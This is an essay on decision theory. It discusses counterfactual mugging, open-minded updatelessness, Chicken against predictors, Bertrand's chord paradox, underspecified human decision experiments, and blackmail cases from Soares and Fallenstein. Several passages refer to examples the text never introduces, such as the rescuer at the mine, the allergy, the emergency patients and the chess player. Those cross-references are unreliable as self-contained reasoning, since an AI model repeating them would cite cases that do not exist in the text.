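Someone who leaves the small box in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem gives up $1,000 that she can see. The usual defence is that her choice is part of the best policy, where a policy is a rule assigning an act to each observation she might make. An updateless decision maker chooses the policy that is best by her prior and follows it whatever she later observes. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) explains that she is called updateless because she chooses a policy before updating on her observations. But if her prior left something out, that policy may be a poor one.

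### Paying for a toss you lost

The standard case for updateless choice comes from *Counterfactual Mugging*, a 2009 post by Vladimir Nesov. Omega is a predictor who never lies and can work out what you would do in situations that never arise. It tells you that it has tossed a fair coin and would have given you $10,000 on heads if you are someone who would pay it $100 on tails. The coin landed tails, so Omega asks you for $100. You had never heard of this game, and you will never meet Omega again.

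Before the toss, a policy of paying $100 on tails was worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing was worth nothing. Now that the coin has landed tails, paying only costs you $100. If you had known about the game beforehand, you could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 if you refused. The argument for paying is that you would have wanted to be the sort of person who pays on tails, and such a person pays when tails comes up.

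The obvious objection to paying is that you already know how the coin landed. Under both causal and evidential decision theory, you should keep your money because handing it over gains you nothing. Nesov strengthens the objection by supposing that the coin was almost certain to land tails, so you never had a real chance of winning the $10,000.

A reader of the post suggested a more familiar version. A firm is selling $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize, and only two are left. You are away, so your neighbour buys one for you, and it loses. Should you pay him back? Many people would, but they may be thinking of the friendship or of favours he might do them later, and neither reason applies to Omega.

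Updateless choice and conditioning usually lead to the same acts. If the outcome after each observation depends only on what you do after that observation, you can find the best policy by choosing the best act for each observation separately, as in Good's proof. In Omega's game, the outcome on heads depends on what you would have done on tails, so you can't choose separately.

The same thing happens whenever somebody tries to keep a secret. *Embedded Agency* (2019), by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, describes a game in which Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low. She can choose to show it to Bob. Bob then states his credence p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob can't see Alice's face, but he is good at working out how she thinks.

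| Alice's policy | Loss with a low card | Loss with a high card | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show low cards only | $0 | $1 | $0.50 |
| Never show a card | $0.25 | $0.25 | $0.25 |

Once Alice sees a low card, showing it costs her nothing and hiding it costs her 25 cents. But if she is someone who shows low cards, Bob will know that a hidden card is high. To keep her high cards secret, she has to hide her low ones too, even if she plays only once.

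### A plan that left something out

*Embedded Agency* points out that updateless choice makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. A comment on Nesov's post shows how an unforeseen possibility could change the best policy. In its example, you open a box and meet either Omega, with probability 1 − p, or a second predictor called No-mega, with probability p. No-mega gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay Omega. Before you open the box, planning to pay Omega is worth $4,950(1 − p) and planning to refuse is worth $10,000p, so you should plan to pay only if p is below about 0.33.

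Suppose you thought that only Omega could be in the box, and planned to pay. Omega comes out, the coin lands tails, and as Omega asks for the money, it mentions that No-mega was just as likely to have been inside. Omega says this to everyone it asks, and No-mega takes that into account. If you had thought of No-mega earlier, you would have planned to refuse, since refusing was worth $5,000 and paying only $2,475. Should you keep to your plan?

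Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, distinguish two kinds of agent. A closed-minded agent keeps to her plan even when she becomes aware of new possibilities, so she would pay. An open-minded agent works out what prior she should have had at the outset, given the possibilities she can now conceive of. She then follows the best policy by that prior, among those that fit what she has already done, so she would refuse.

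An open-minded agent still doesn't condition on what she observes, even though she knows that Omega came out of the box and that the coin landed tails. If the chance of No-mega were only 0.1, the expected value in advance would be $4,455 for paying and $1,000 for refusing, so she should hand over the $100.

Closed-mindedness isn't well defined in every case. For example, a board game player may discover a rule that forbids the move she had planned, and resolving to stick to the plan doesn't determine what she should do instead.

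### Chicken with a predictor

Macé and colleagues develop their proposal using the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or dare. Alice plays against a predictor who moves first but has already worked out her policy and chooses the best response to it. A crash is worth −10 to Alice. Swerving when the predictor dares is worth −1, and daring when the predictor swerves is worth 0.

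If Alice's policy is to swerve whenever the predictor dares, the predictor will dare and she will get −1. If her policy is to dare whatever happens, the predictor will swerve and she will get 0. She should therefore plan to dare, even though swerving would be better if she ever saw the predictor dare.

The second version of the game adds a "crazy" predictor, who dares whatever Alice's policy is. Such an opponent needn't be irrational. In a more realistic negotiation, it might be someone who has sworn to reject any offer that violates a principle of fairness Alice has never heard of. Let c be Alice's prior credence that she faces the crazy predictor. The values of her two policies are

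always dare: c × (−10) + (1 − c) × 0 = −10c

swerve if the predictor dares: −1

The second value is −1 because both predictors dare against that policy. Swerving is therefore better when c is above 0.1. If c is 0.05, she should plan to dare, which is worth −0.5. If the predictor dares against this policy, Alice can infer that it is the crazy one, because the normal one would have swerved. An updateless Alice still dares, even though she knows they will crash.

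Suppose Alice has never considered that a predictor might be crazy and dare no matter what she does. She plans to dare and expects the predictor to swerve. When it dares instead, she thinks of this possibility for the first time. Her next move depends on what kind of decision maker she is and on how much credence she now thinks she should have given that possibility at the start.

| | c should have been 0.05 | c should have been 0.2 |
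|---|---|---|
| Conditions on what she sees | Swerves | Swerves |
| Closed-minded | Dares | Dares |
| Open-minded | Dares | Swerves |

Macé and colleagues don't say how Alice should arrive at c. She could simply split her credence equally between the two types, which makes c 0.5. She might do better to consider what sort of process produces opponents like hers and how often it produces crazy ones. Macé and colleagues mention reverse Bayesianism but accept the objections to it as a general rule.

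### Giving opponents a way out of your commitment

A driver who throws her steering wheel out of the window wins at Chicken because she can't put it back. Critics of open-mindedness say that it lets Alice undo this kind of commitment. The normal predictor can foresee that if it dares, Alice will think of crazy predictors, and that she will then swerve if she decides that c should have been above 0.1. It will therefore dare, and she will get −1 against an opponent who would have swerved if she had been closed-minded.

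Macé and colleagues accept that this can happen and call it exploitation. They answer that Alice has to do well against both predictors. If c should have been 0.2, always daring was worth −2 and swerving was worth −1, so an Alice who had thought of everything at the start would have planned to swerve, and the normal predictor would have exploited her too.

They also consider a compromise, in which Alice revises her policy unless that would make her exploitable. They reject it because, in this game, it requires her to dare even if she thinks c should have been 0.9.

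Their answer is convincing if Alice settles on the right c, but her opponent can also influence her choice. Suppose she should have started with 0.05, but seeing the predictor dare shakes her so much that she settles on 0.5. She will then swerve, and her policy will be worth −1 instead of −0.5. A shrewd opponent could do something outrageous just to make her think it had been likely all along. To resist this, Alice has to let the predictor's move remind her of a possibility without treating the move as evidence that the possibility was likely, which is hard for anyone who has just seen it happen.

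The proposal grew out of a worry that, if the first party to commit has an advantage, an early AI system might rush into a commitment before it had considered many possibilities. Open-mindedness would let it correct the commitment later, but its rivals could still race to confront it with threats it hadn't considered. Macé and colleagues allow that an open-minded agent might want to become closed-minded, for example if a fixed policy is easier for others to predict and so more effective as a commitment.

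### Whose starting credences to use

An earlier theory gives open-mindedness some support. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) starts from a puzzle in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time over two minutes. Eating a piece is worth its size, so the whole apple is worth 1. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. For each piece, she is better off accepting it, whatever she does about the others. She therefore accepts them all and ends up with −9, when she could have stopped after a hundred pieces and stayed in Eden.

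Eve would avoid this if she could bind herself in advance to stop. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who devised the case, concluded that her trouble comes from being unable to bind herself and isn't the fault of standard decision theory. Meacham objects that this amounts to saying she would be fine in some other situation. He describes a rule, cohesive decision theory, that tells people to do what they would have bound themselves to do. It ranks each complete strategy S by

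Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w)

where the sum runs over possible worlds w, ic(w : S) is the agent's initial credence in w on the supposition that she follows S, and iu(w) is her initial utility for w. She then performs whatever act the best strategy assigns to her present situation. This doesn't require her to have made a plan earlier, or to have any special willpower.

People often ask Meacham why anyone should defer to their own initial credences when they have better ones now. He replies that if the objection assumes that people should maximise expected utility by their current credences, it assumes the theory in dispute. We should judge the rule of deferring to initial credences by whether its advice is good, and sometimes it isn't. Suppose an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere at her local bar. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so the rule requires her to go, even though she expects to give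 in and drink once she is there.

Meacham considers three meanings of "initial credences". They could be the first credences the agent ever had, but he finds that choice arbitrary. They could be the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence. Or they could be the initial credences of an ideal subject in her situation. Alice's first credences didn't include crazy predictors, so she counts as closed-minded on the first meaning. An ideal subject would presumably have thought of crazy predictors, so on the third meaning Alice should revise her policy.

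Alice may not know what an ideal subject would have believed. Meacham has a second version of the rule for this case, which averages over the initial credences that the agent thinks might be the relevant ones. If Alice thinks c should have been either 0.02 or 0.3, with equal probability, the average is 0.16. Always daring is then worth −1.6, and she should swerve.

### Learning which prior was right

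Demski's *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024) begins with a longer version of Omega's game. Omega returns every week, asks for another $100, and explains each time that it is still using the original toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have brought you $10,000 every week. The calculation never changes, so an updateless agent keeps paying. After a hundred weeks, she has paid $10,000 because of a coin she saw land tails two years ago. Demski suspects that many readers who would pay once will feel foolish by then, though some readers of the essay said they would go on paying.

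His other example is harder to dismiss. Suppose your prior gave a credence of 0.01 to being born in Lizard World, where powerful lizards give $1,000,000 to anyone whose policy is to act on what she has observed. In advance, refusing to pay Omega had an expected value of $10,000, while paying had an expected value of 0.99 × $4,950, or about $4,900. You should therefore refuse, even though you have lived on Earth all your life and have never met such a lizard.

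People who say that an updateless agent pays Omega assume that her prior contains the coin, the two payments and nothing else that matters. This assumption isn't in the problem statement. The reader even has to reconstruct her earlier credence of 1/2 in heads, because by the time she chooses, she knows that the coin landed tails. An agent who has to learn about the world needs a broad prior, which is likely to include some strange possibilities.

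One critic replied that anyone can have a strange prior, and that someone who updates on evidence might also believe that a god will reward her after death for never eating apples. Demski answered that evidence can at least lower her credence in this god, whereas evidence about Lizard World makes no difference to an updateless agent. Another critic suggested that worlds with the opposite rewards would cancel out Lizard World. Demski agreed that he had overstated how often worlds like Lizard World would determine the agent's choice, but he didn't expect everything to cancel.

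He discusses a compromise in which the agent eventually conditions on each fact, but not immediately. She would pay Omega for a while and then stop. He doesn't firmly endorse it, and its drawback is that an agent who expects to stop paying may want to change herself into one who won't. In 2024 he could answer that nobody had proved that updateless agents would keep their own decision rule. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, have since sketched basic results on when agents using several versions of updateless decision theory keep their properties over time.

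Demski's main argument is that people are unsure which prior they should use, so they should revise it as they learn more. They are in a similar position to designers who want an AI system to act on humanity's own prior but have narrowed it down to two candidates, one of which would lead to catastrophe. The designers would want the system to find out which candidate is right and use it, instead of treating both as equally good forever. Revising a prior in this way goes beyond adding new possibilities, though Macé and colleagues had already allowed an agent's principles for setting priors to change as she reflects.

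If a prior can be wrong, there must be a standard for getting it right, and that standard can't just be accuracy. If a coin landed tails, the most accurate credence in tails is 1. An agent who "corrected" her prior to 1 would refuse to pay Omega, exactly as if she had conditioned on the result. Under open-mindedness, she must therefore be allowed to correct some starting credences, but not to change others merely because she now knows the answer.

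### A digit of pi

It isn't too hard to tell whether a possibility was foreseen in the cases of coins and crazy predictors. You knew the coin could land either way and then learned which way it landed, whereas Alice hadn't thought of crazy predictors at all until the idea occurred to her. Mathematics is more difficult, because a mathematical truth could never have been false, yet people can be as unsure of one as they are of a coin toss.

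In *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, a sequel to his first post, Nesov replaces the coin with the 10,000th decimal digit of pi. Omega tells you the digit is 8 and asks for $100 because it is even. If it had been odd, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided you would pay if it was even. Let q be your prior credence that the digit is odd. The expected value of paying was then 10,000q − 100(1 − q) dollars, which is positive if q is above about 0.01. If you had no idea what the digit was, q was 0.5 and you should pay.

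An ideal subject of the kind Meacham describes might refuse to pay. The probability axioms give every logical truth a probability of 1, and decision theorists usually extend this to mathematics, so her q would be 0. Alice did better by asking what an ideal subject would have believed about predictors, but asking the same question about the digit removes the reason for paying. You could say the relevant subject is ideal in what she thinks of but not in what she can calculate, though that needs a justification.

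Keeping the original policy can cause trouble too. According to *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012), consistency seems to require an agent who pays for the digit to keep paying even when the fact looks as obvious to her as 2 + 2 = 4. A comment on Nesov's sequel argues that there is no objective answer to what you would do if 1 were even, but a predictor can work out how you would respond if someone told you that a digit was even. Omega's game makes sense if Omega predicts that response, but we still need a prior for the digit. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) describes an attempt to rate mathematical theories by how many randomly chosen consistency tests they pass. This method runs into problems when Omega has to evaluate what the agent would do if a digit of pi were different.

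Macé and colleagues set mathematical uncertainty aside, but it can arise in their game. Suppose Alice has read the predictor's program, realised that it might dare whatever she did, given this a credence of 0.05, and planned to dare. If the predictor then dares, she can infer that it is the crazy one, but this is an ordinary observation, so she should keep to her plan and crash. Suppose she instead works through the program and proves that it always dares. She has reached the same conclusion and hasn't thought of any new possibility, but she may reasonably say that 0.05 was a mistake, since a better reasoner with the same program would have started at 1. If she is right, she should swerve. Her payoff differs by 9 units depending on whether we treat the proof as new evidence or as a correction to her original credence.

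One could say that the agent should ignore only the possibilities she was able to rule out when she chose her policy. Then nobody should pay because 2 + 2 might have been odd, and Alice should swerve if she had time to finish the proof before the game. But someone who first hears of Omega when it asks for her money never chose a policy. *Decision Theory is multifaceted* asks what maximising value "from the start" means for her, since the start could be the moment of decision, her first conscious moment or the beginning of the universe. If she looked up the digit yesterday, she should pay Omega if the start was in her schooldays, but refuse if it was this morning.

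## What makes the right answer to a decision problem well defined

Whether to pay Omega for a digit of pi depends on when the decision maker is supposed to have started, which the problem statement leaves open. One might conclude that the problem has no right answer until somebody fills the gap. This suggests an argument for staying within the statement:

1. A choice is right or wrong only by some standard.
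2. A complete specification supplies a standard, because one can compute the best act from it.
3. If people may bring in considerations from outside the specification, that standard disappears and nothing replaces it.
4. So we should judge a decision maker on the specification alone.

Restricting a decision problem to its stated information is attractive because it gives an examiner a way to mark answers. In McCarthy's example of the river puzzle, a solver who may bring in helicopters and sea monsters can defend any answer and attack any other.

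### Jackson's three drugs

A choice needs a standard, but there can be more than one. *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection* (Jackson, 1991) describes a doctor, Jill, who has three drugs for her patient John. Drug A would relieve his illness without fully curing it. Of drugs B and C, one would cure him and the other would kill him, and she can't tell which. Suppose a cure is worth 100, relief 80 and death 0.

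| | B is the cure (0.5) | C is the cure (0.5) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Drug B | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Drug C | 0 | 100 | 50 |

Jill should prescribe A. Like the rescuer at the mine, she can be certain that this isn't the best act given all the facts. *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals* (Hájek, 2024) gives a standard statement of objective consequentialism, on which the right act is the one with the best consequences. By that standard, prescribing A is wrong. *What We Together Do* (Parfit, 1988) distinguishes objective from subjective rightness. Jill needs to decide by the subjective kind, because she can't try for the best outcome without gambling with John's life.

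Now suppose the table comes from a hospital leaflet, and Jill remembers a fact that the leaflet leaves out, that John's twin had the same illness, took drug B and recovered. This raises her credence that B is the cure to 0.95, so B is worth 95 and she should prescribe it.

Although she has gone outside the specification, she still has a standard, the best act given everything she has learned. Carnap's requirement of total evidence leads to the same standard. It rules out some choices. Drug C is now worth only 5, so prescribing it would be a mistake. Similarly, the dunce can't justify waiting for a winged horse at a real river, because his credence that one will arrive should be tiny. The third premise is therefore false.

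Total evidence is harder for other people to check, but a standard can exist even if nobody can easily apply it. A committee that has only the leaflet will think Jill took a terrible risk, and it can't judge her fairly until it hears about the twin. The philosopher Feldman, who retells Jackson's case, argues more generally that appealing to expected utility doesn't answer the objection that utilitarianism is impractical.

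### Bertrand's chord

The second premise depends on our being able to recognise a complete specification. In 1889 the mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a question that looks complete but is not fully specified. If you draw a chord at random across a circle, what is the probability that it is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle?

A chord is long enough if its midpoint is less than half a radius from the centre. The probability that a chord is long enough depends on how one picks it.

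| Method | Which chords are long | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Pick a radius, pick a random point on it, and draw the chord at right angles to the radius there | Those through the inner half of the radius | 1/2 |
| Pick a point on the circle and draw the chord in a random direction from it | Those in the middle 60 of the 180 degrees | 1/3 |
| Pick a random midpoint from the area inside the circle | Those with midpoints in the inner circle, which has a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

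Each method treats a different set of possibilities as equally likely. Bertrand concluded that the question was badly posed.

In *The Well-Posed Problem*, Jaynes (1973) argued that the details missing from Bertrand's question help to answer it. Bertrand didn't give the circle's size or position, so if the question has a definite answer, that answer must be the same for a slightly smaller circle, or for one slightly to the left. Jaynes imagined tossing long straws onto a floor and asked which patterns of straws would meet this requirement.

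Let F(x) be the probability that a chord's midpoint lies within a fraction x of the radius from the centre. Draw a smaller circle around the same centre, with a radius a times as long. Among the straws that cross the smaller circle, the midpoints must follow the same rule:

F(ax) / F(a) = F(x)

This is true only if F(x) = x^q for some positive number q, which makes the probability of a long chord (1/2)^q. The probability is 1/2 if q is 1 and 1/4 if q is 2. The method that gives 1/3 doesn't fit the rule, because a pattern of straws that gave 1/3 on one circle would give about 0.48 on a circle half the size inside it.

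The value of q follows from requiring that the pattern of straws stay the same when the circle moves slightly. For straws lying in a given direction, a small move adds the same amount to each straw's position relative to the centre. Evenly spaced straws therefore stay evenly spaced, and even spacing means that q is 1. If q were 2, the straws would be denser further from one particular centre, so a neighbouring circle would have a different pattern. Jaynes's answer is therefore 1/2.

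Jaynes and Charles Tyler tested this prediction by tossing broom straws from a standing position at a five-inch circle on the floor. The chords from 128 successful tosses fitted the predicted distribution closely. Jaynes had expected this because any other distribution would have to differ between neighbouring circles, and someone who can't reliably hit a circle lacks the skill to produce such differences.

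Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, objects that the answer depends on using straws to draw the chords. Suppose we instead throw darts, each marking the midpoint of a chord. If we move the circle, the dart stays where it is and becomes the midpoint of a different chord. The requirement that the circle's position shouldn't matter now implies that the darts are spread evenly over the area, so the answer is 1/4.

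Drory also derives 1/3 from the same symmetries. In his own experiment, he stood a pointed stick on a random point of a circle and let it fall. It fell across the circle in 363 of 700 attempts, and 123 of the resulting chords, about 34%, were long. Each experiment supports the calculation for its own way of choosing a chord, but neither shows which way Bertrand meant.

Bertrand's question on its own rules out very few answers. *The Principles of Probability* (2025) proves that any answer from 0 to 1 is consistent with a version of the principle of indifference that requires only that rotating the circle make no difference.

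*Invariant universal averages and Bertrand's paradox* (2026) separates the easy problem of specifying what one randomises, such as a stick or a pair of pebbles, from the hard problem of what "at random" then means. One proposed solution to the hard problem is to average over all the ways of randomising. The philosopher Nicholas Shackel objects that the many ways of taking this average disagree, so the paradox returns. According to *Are quantum measurements universal?* (2026), the average is unique once someone has specified the object and a way of measuring its possible positions, but indifference can't supply that measure.

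### Circumstances that ought to be stated

Jaynes thinks we may ignore only some of what a problem leaves out. He observes that Bertrand did not mention the number of oysters in Chesapeake Bay, and that the answer should not depend on it. But he holds that a problem should include every circumstance that common sense tells us may affect the result, and that if we omit one, we have failed to state the full problem.

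By this test, the doctor's treatment table is incomplete because it omits the allergy. Assuming that the problem has a definite answer doesn't make the allergy irrelevant.

The test works only for circumstances that somebody has thought of, and some questions leave out too much for it to help. Jaynes gives the example of finding the probability that a mixture of water and wine is at least three quarters wine, given that it is at least half wine. If every share of wine from 1/2 to 1 is equally likely, the answer is 1/2. If every ratio of water to wine from 0 to 1 is equally likely, it is 1/3. Jaynes suspected that no answer could be independent of everything this question leaves open. He still thought we should presume, as a courtesy, that a problem has a definite answer until someone proves otherwise.

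### What an experimenter has to tell people

Psychologists and computer scientists often report that people made bad decisions in an experiment. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025), in *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, propose that researchers should make such claims only if a rational agent who perfectly understood what the participants were told could have worked out the best response.

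The participants therefore need to know the possible states, the available acts and how the experimenter will score each act in each state. They also need enough information to condition their credences on what they see. The best response is the act with the highest expected score under those credences. Someone who takes an umbrella because rain was forecast may have chosen the best response even if no rain falls.

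In one of their examples, participants see a computer's prediction of whether a flight will be late and decide whether to book it.

| | On time | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Book | 0.5 | −1 |
| Do not book | −0.5 | 0.8 |

If the probability of a delay is d, booking is worth 0.5 − 1.5d and not booking is worth −0.5 + 1.3d, so booking is better if d is below about 0.36. Suppose participants know only that the computer correctly predicts 80% of late flights and 80% of punctual ones, and that it predicts a delay for this flight. If half of all flights are late, d is 0.8 and they shouldn't book. If only 10% are late, d is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or about 0.31, and they should. So if the experimenter hasn't told participants how common delays are, their refusal to book doesn't show that they trust the computer too much.

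Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies, published between 2018 and 2021, of how people make decisions with help from AI. Their definition of a decision problem applied to 39 of these, and the researchers in all 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information, seven in every condition and three in some conditions. Four papers had too little detail to tell. The two coders each read about half of the studies and discussed the difficult ones, so another pair might classify a few differently, but probably not enough to change the overall result.

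Participants also know things the researcher never told them, such as which airlines tend to be late. A researcher who relies on this knowledge is partly testing whether participants' beliefs match the flights she happened to choose. She can ask for each participant's own prediction before showing the computer's, and include both in her model of the problem. Hullman and colleagues don't suggest telling people to forget what they know.

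Even a fully specified problem can be useless for the researcher's purpose. In another of their examples, participants see an election forecast, decide whether to vote, and win money if their candidate wins a simulated election. The simulation ignores their votes, but nobody tells them. If the researcher explains this and makes voting cost 25 cents, the best response is never to vote. She can then measure how many people misunderstood the task, but she won't learn which forecast display helps real voters.

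The requirement limits what a critic may conclude. If participants didn't have enough information, the researcher can still find that they were more accurate with the computer's help than without it, but she can't say that those without it decided badly. A doctor also can't use the requirement to justify ignoring an allergy she knows about.

### When the score fixes the answer

Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, shows how completely a specification can determine the right answer. Statistical formulas have a long record of beating experts, and he argues that this result follows almost by definition once someone has fixed the outcome, the data and a way of scoring predictions on average.

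Suppose we want to predict a yes-or-no outcome for N people. Person i has recorded data xᵢ and outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. Making the prediction p when the outcome is y has a cost S(p, y), and we judge a method by its average cost:

average cost = (1/N) Σᵢ S(pᵢ, yᵢ)

Everyone with the same data must get the same prediction. Let nₓ be the number of people with data x, and let qₓ be the share of them whose outcome is yes. Grouping people by their data gives

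average cost = Σₓ (nₓ/N) [qₓ S(p(x), 1) + (1 − qₓ) S(p(x), 0)]

Each prediction p(x) appears in only one bracket, so we can minimise the brackets separately. The best prediction for a group therefore depends only on its rate qₓ and on the costs. If the cost is the squared error (p − y)², the bracket is qₓ(1 − p)² + (1 − qₓ)p², which is lowest when p = qₓ. Recht calls this "metrical determinism".

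For example, suppose that 90 of 100 people with the same data go to the cinema. Predicting a probability of 0.9 that each of them goes gives an average squared error of 0.09, the lowest possible with a single prediction for the whole group. An expert who feels surer and predicts 0.99 for each has an average squared error of about 0.098.

The derivation depends on giving everyone with the same data the same prediction, which rules out using facts missing from the data, such as a broken leg. Suppose five of the ten people who stay at home have a leg in plaster, and an expert can see this although the data don't include it. She can predict 0 for those five and 90/95 for the others, which reduces the average loss to about 0.047 and gives her the better average score.

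Recht's derivation alone can't explain why experts usually failed to beat formulas even when they had more information. The explanation also depends on the evidence that experts use their extra information badly or weigh the facts inconsistently.

The derivation uses the rates among the people whose outcomes we are predicting. Nobody knows those rates in advance, so in practice we have to estimate them from earlier cases. Recht warns that populations change and formulas go out of date, and that medical risk assessments may stay the same for decades even though they become ineffective within years.

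Somebody also has to choose how much weight to give each kind of mistake, because the calculation doesn't determine the weights. With the emergency patients, weighting one kind of mistake more heavily reversed the comparison between the doctor and the formula. Recht adds that doctors and judges often consider benefits that the scores don't measure, and that people affected by a decision care more about its effect on them than about the average.

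### A procedure that nobody could run

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein look for a more ambitious specification, a procedure that takes a description of an environment and an agent in it and returns the best act available to that agent. Nobody could run such a procedure, but it would define what practical methods should approximate. They want to use it in designing AI systems, and argue that someone who can't define the best decision in theory probably isn't ready to build methods for finding it in practice.

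The input to this procedure is the whole environment, including whatever a problem statement would leave out. Their example of the danger of using less is a program meant to evolve an oscillating circuit. It would have done so on a simulated circuit board, but on a real one it turned the board's tracks into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers, which a simulation would have omitted.

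A complete description still isn't enough, because the procedure must work out what would happen if the agent took each available action. If the agent is a deterministic program, it will take only one of them. The others have probability 0, so evidential decision theory has the same trouble with them as in the smoking lesion problem, and adding a little randomness may not help. Suppose an agent would take the best action only if cosmic rays had damaged it. Taking that action would then be evidence of damage, so evidential decision theory might reject it.

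Soares and Fallenstein also describe a blackmail case. An agent trading on the stock market thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher, who knows whether there is a scandal and can predict the agent perfectly, may send a message asking for $100 million. She sends it only if either there is no scandal and the agent will pay, or there is a scandal and the agent won't. The message explains all this.

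Once the message arrives, paying is a sign that there is no scandal, so an evidential decision theorist prefers losing $100 million to losing $150 million. The table compares agents who would pay with agents who would refuse.

| | Loss if no scandal (99.6%) | Loss if scandal (0.4%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would pay | $100 million | $150 million | $100.2 million |
| Would refuse | $0 | $150 million | $0.6 million |

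Causal decision theory recommends refusing, since paying can't prevent the scandal. But the theory does badly in a second case, in which the researcher can release a computer virus that will cost the agent at least $150 million unless the agent pays her $100 million. She will release it only if she is sure that the agent will pay. Once the virus is out, paying is cheaper, so a causal decision theorist pays. The researcher can foresee this and release the virus, but she never releases it against an agent who would refuse.

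Soares and Fallenstein conclude that neither theory is the procedure they want. A causal decision theorist can reply that paying is the best act once the virus is out, and that agents who would refuse do better only because they never face that choice. Both sides can agree on every fact about the environment and still disagree about which act is best. We therefore need to add to the second premise of the argument for staying within the statement that a specification supplies a standard only together with a rule for evaluating acts.

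### Leaving evidence to epistemology

A defender of the specification might reply that decision theory takes whatever credences and utilities a person has and works out which act is best by them. Epistemology, the theory of knowledge and justified belief, covers whether those credences are reasonable. On this view, omitted information never makes a choice irrational. If Jill has forgotten about John's twin, her credence of 0.5 may be unreasonable, but prescribing drug A is still the right choice given that credence.

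This division is a sensible way to locate a mistake. If Jill's credence is already 0.95 and she prescribes A because the leaflet recommends it, she has failed to act on her own beliefs. If she never consulted her memory, she made her mistake earlier. But the division doesn't make the leaflet's credences hers. Someone who asks what to do needs good credences as well as a good calculation, so decision theory in this narrow sense can give only part of the advice.

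A recent argument against the division starts from evidence too unspecific to support an exact credence. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines a stranger who pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste out of a bag. Any exact credence that the next item will be toothpaste seems arbitrary. If no exact credence is reasonable, we have no reasonable figure to put into an expected utility calculation, so whether the usual theory applies depends on the evidence.

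The same may be true of Newcomb's problem. A long record of correct predictions can justify one exact credence that the million is there if you take one box, and another if you take both. Evidential decision theory can calculate an answer from these. Causal decision theory instead uses your unconditional credence, q, that the million is there, and the record doesn't obviously justify an exact value for q. Causal decision theory can still recommend taking both boxes, because that is better by $1,000 for every value of q.

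It matters more in a case by Jack Spencer and Ian Wells. You may take an envelope containing $40, a red box or a blue box. A reliable predictor has put $100 in the blue box if he expected you to take the red one, $100 in the red box if he expected you to take the blue one, and $50 in each if he expected you to take the envelope. Let r, b and e be your credences that he predicted red, blue and the envelope. On causal decision theory,

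value of the red box = 100b + 50e

value of the blue box = 100r + 50e

The expected values of the two boxes add up to $100, since r + b + e = 1. At least one box is therefore worth $50 or more, so causal decision theory never recommends the envelope. Yet people who take a box usually get nothing, while people who take the envelope always get $40. Spencer and Wells conclude that causal decision theory is false.

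The defence from unspecific evidence is that you have no good reason to hold any exact credences r, b and e. If you base them on what you expect to do, they won't stay fixed. Once you expect to take the red box, you should think the money is in the blue one, which gives you a reason to take the blue one instead. Without exact credences, causal decision theory makes no recommendation, so it doesn't recommend a losing box. If someone adopts unjustified credences and then loses money, her theory of choice isn't to blame.

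One might object that some box beats the envelope whatever the credences are, so you don't need to know them. But it isn't the same box each time. Red is better for some credences and blue for others, and you have to choose one of them. (If you could toss a coin that the predictor couldn't foresee, choosing a box by the toss would be worth $50 whatever your credences were, but the problem doesn't include that option.)

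As with the smoking lesion, we can fairly test a theory by how its followers fare only if their credences fit their evidence. But the defence relies on the claim that exact credences are unreasonable in these cases, which many Bayesians would deny. A person without exact credences also still has to choose. If her credences cover a wide enough range and she judges each option by its lowest expected value, she will choose the envelope. But by the same rule, she would pay not to hear her friend's report about the coin and the chess player.
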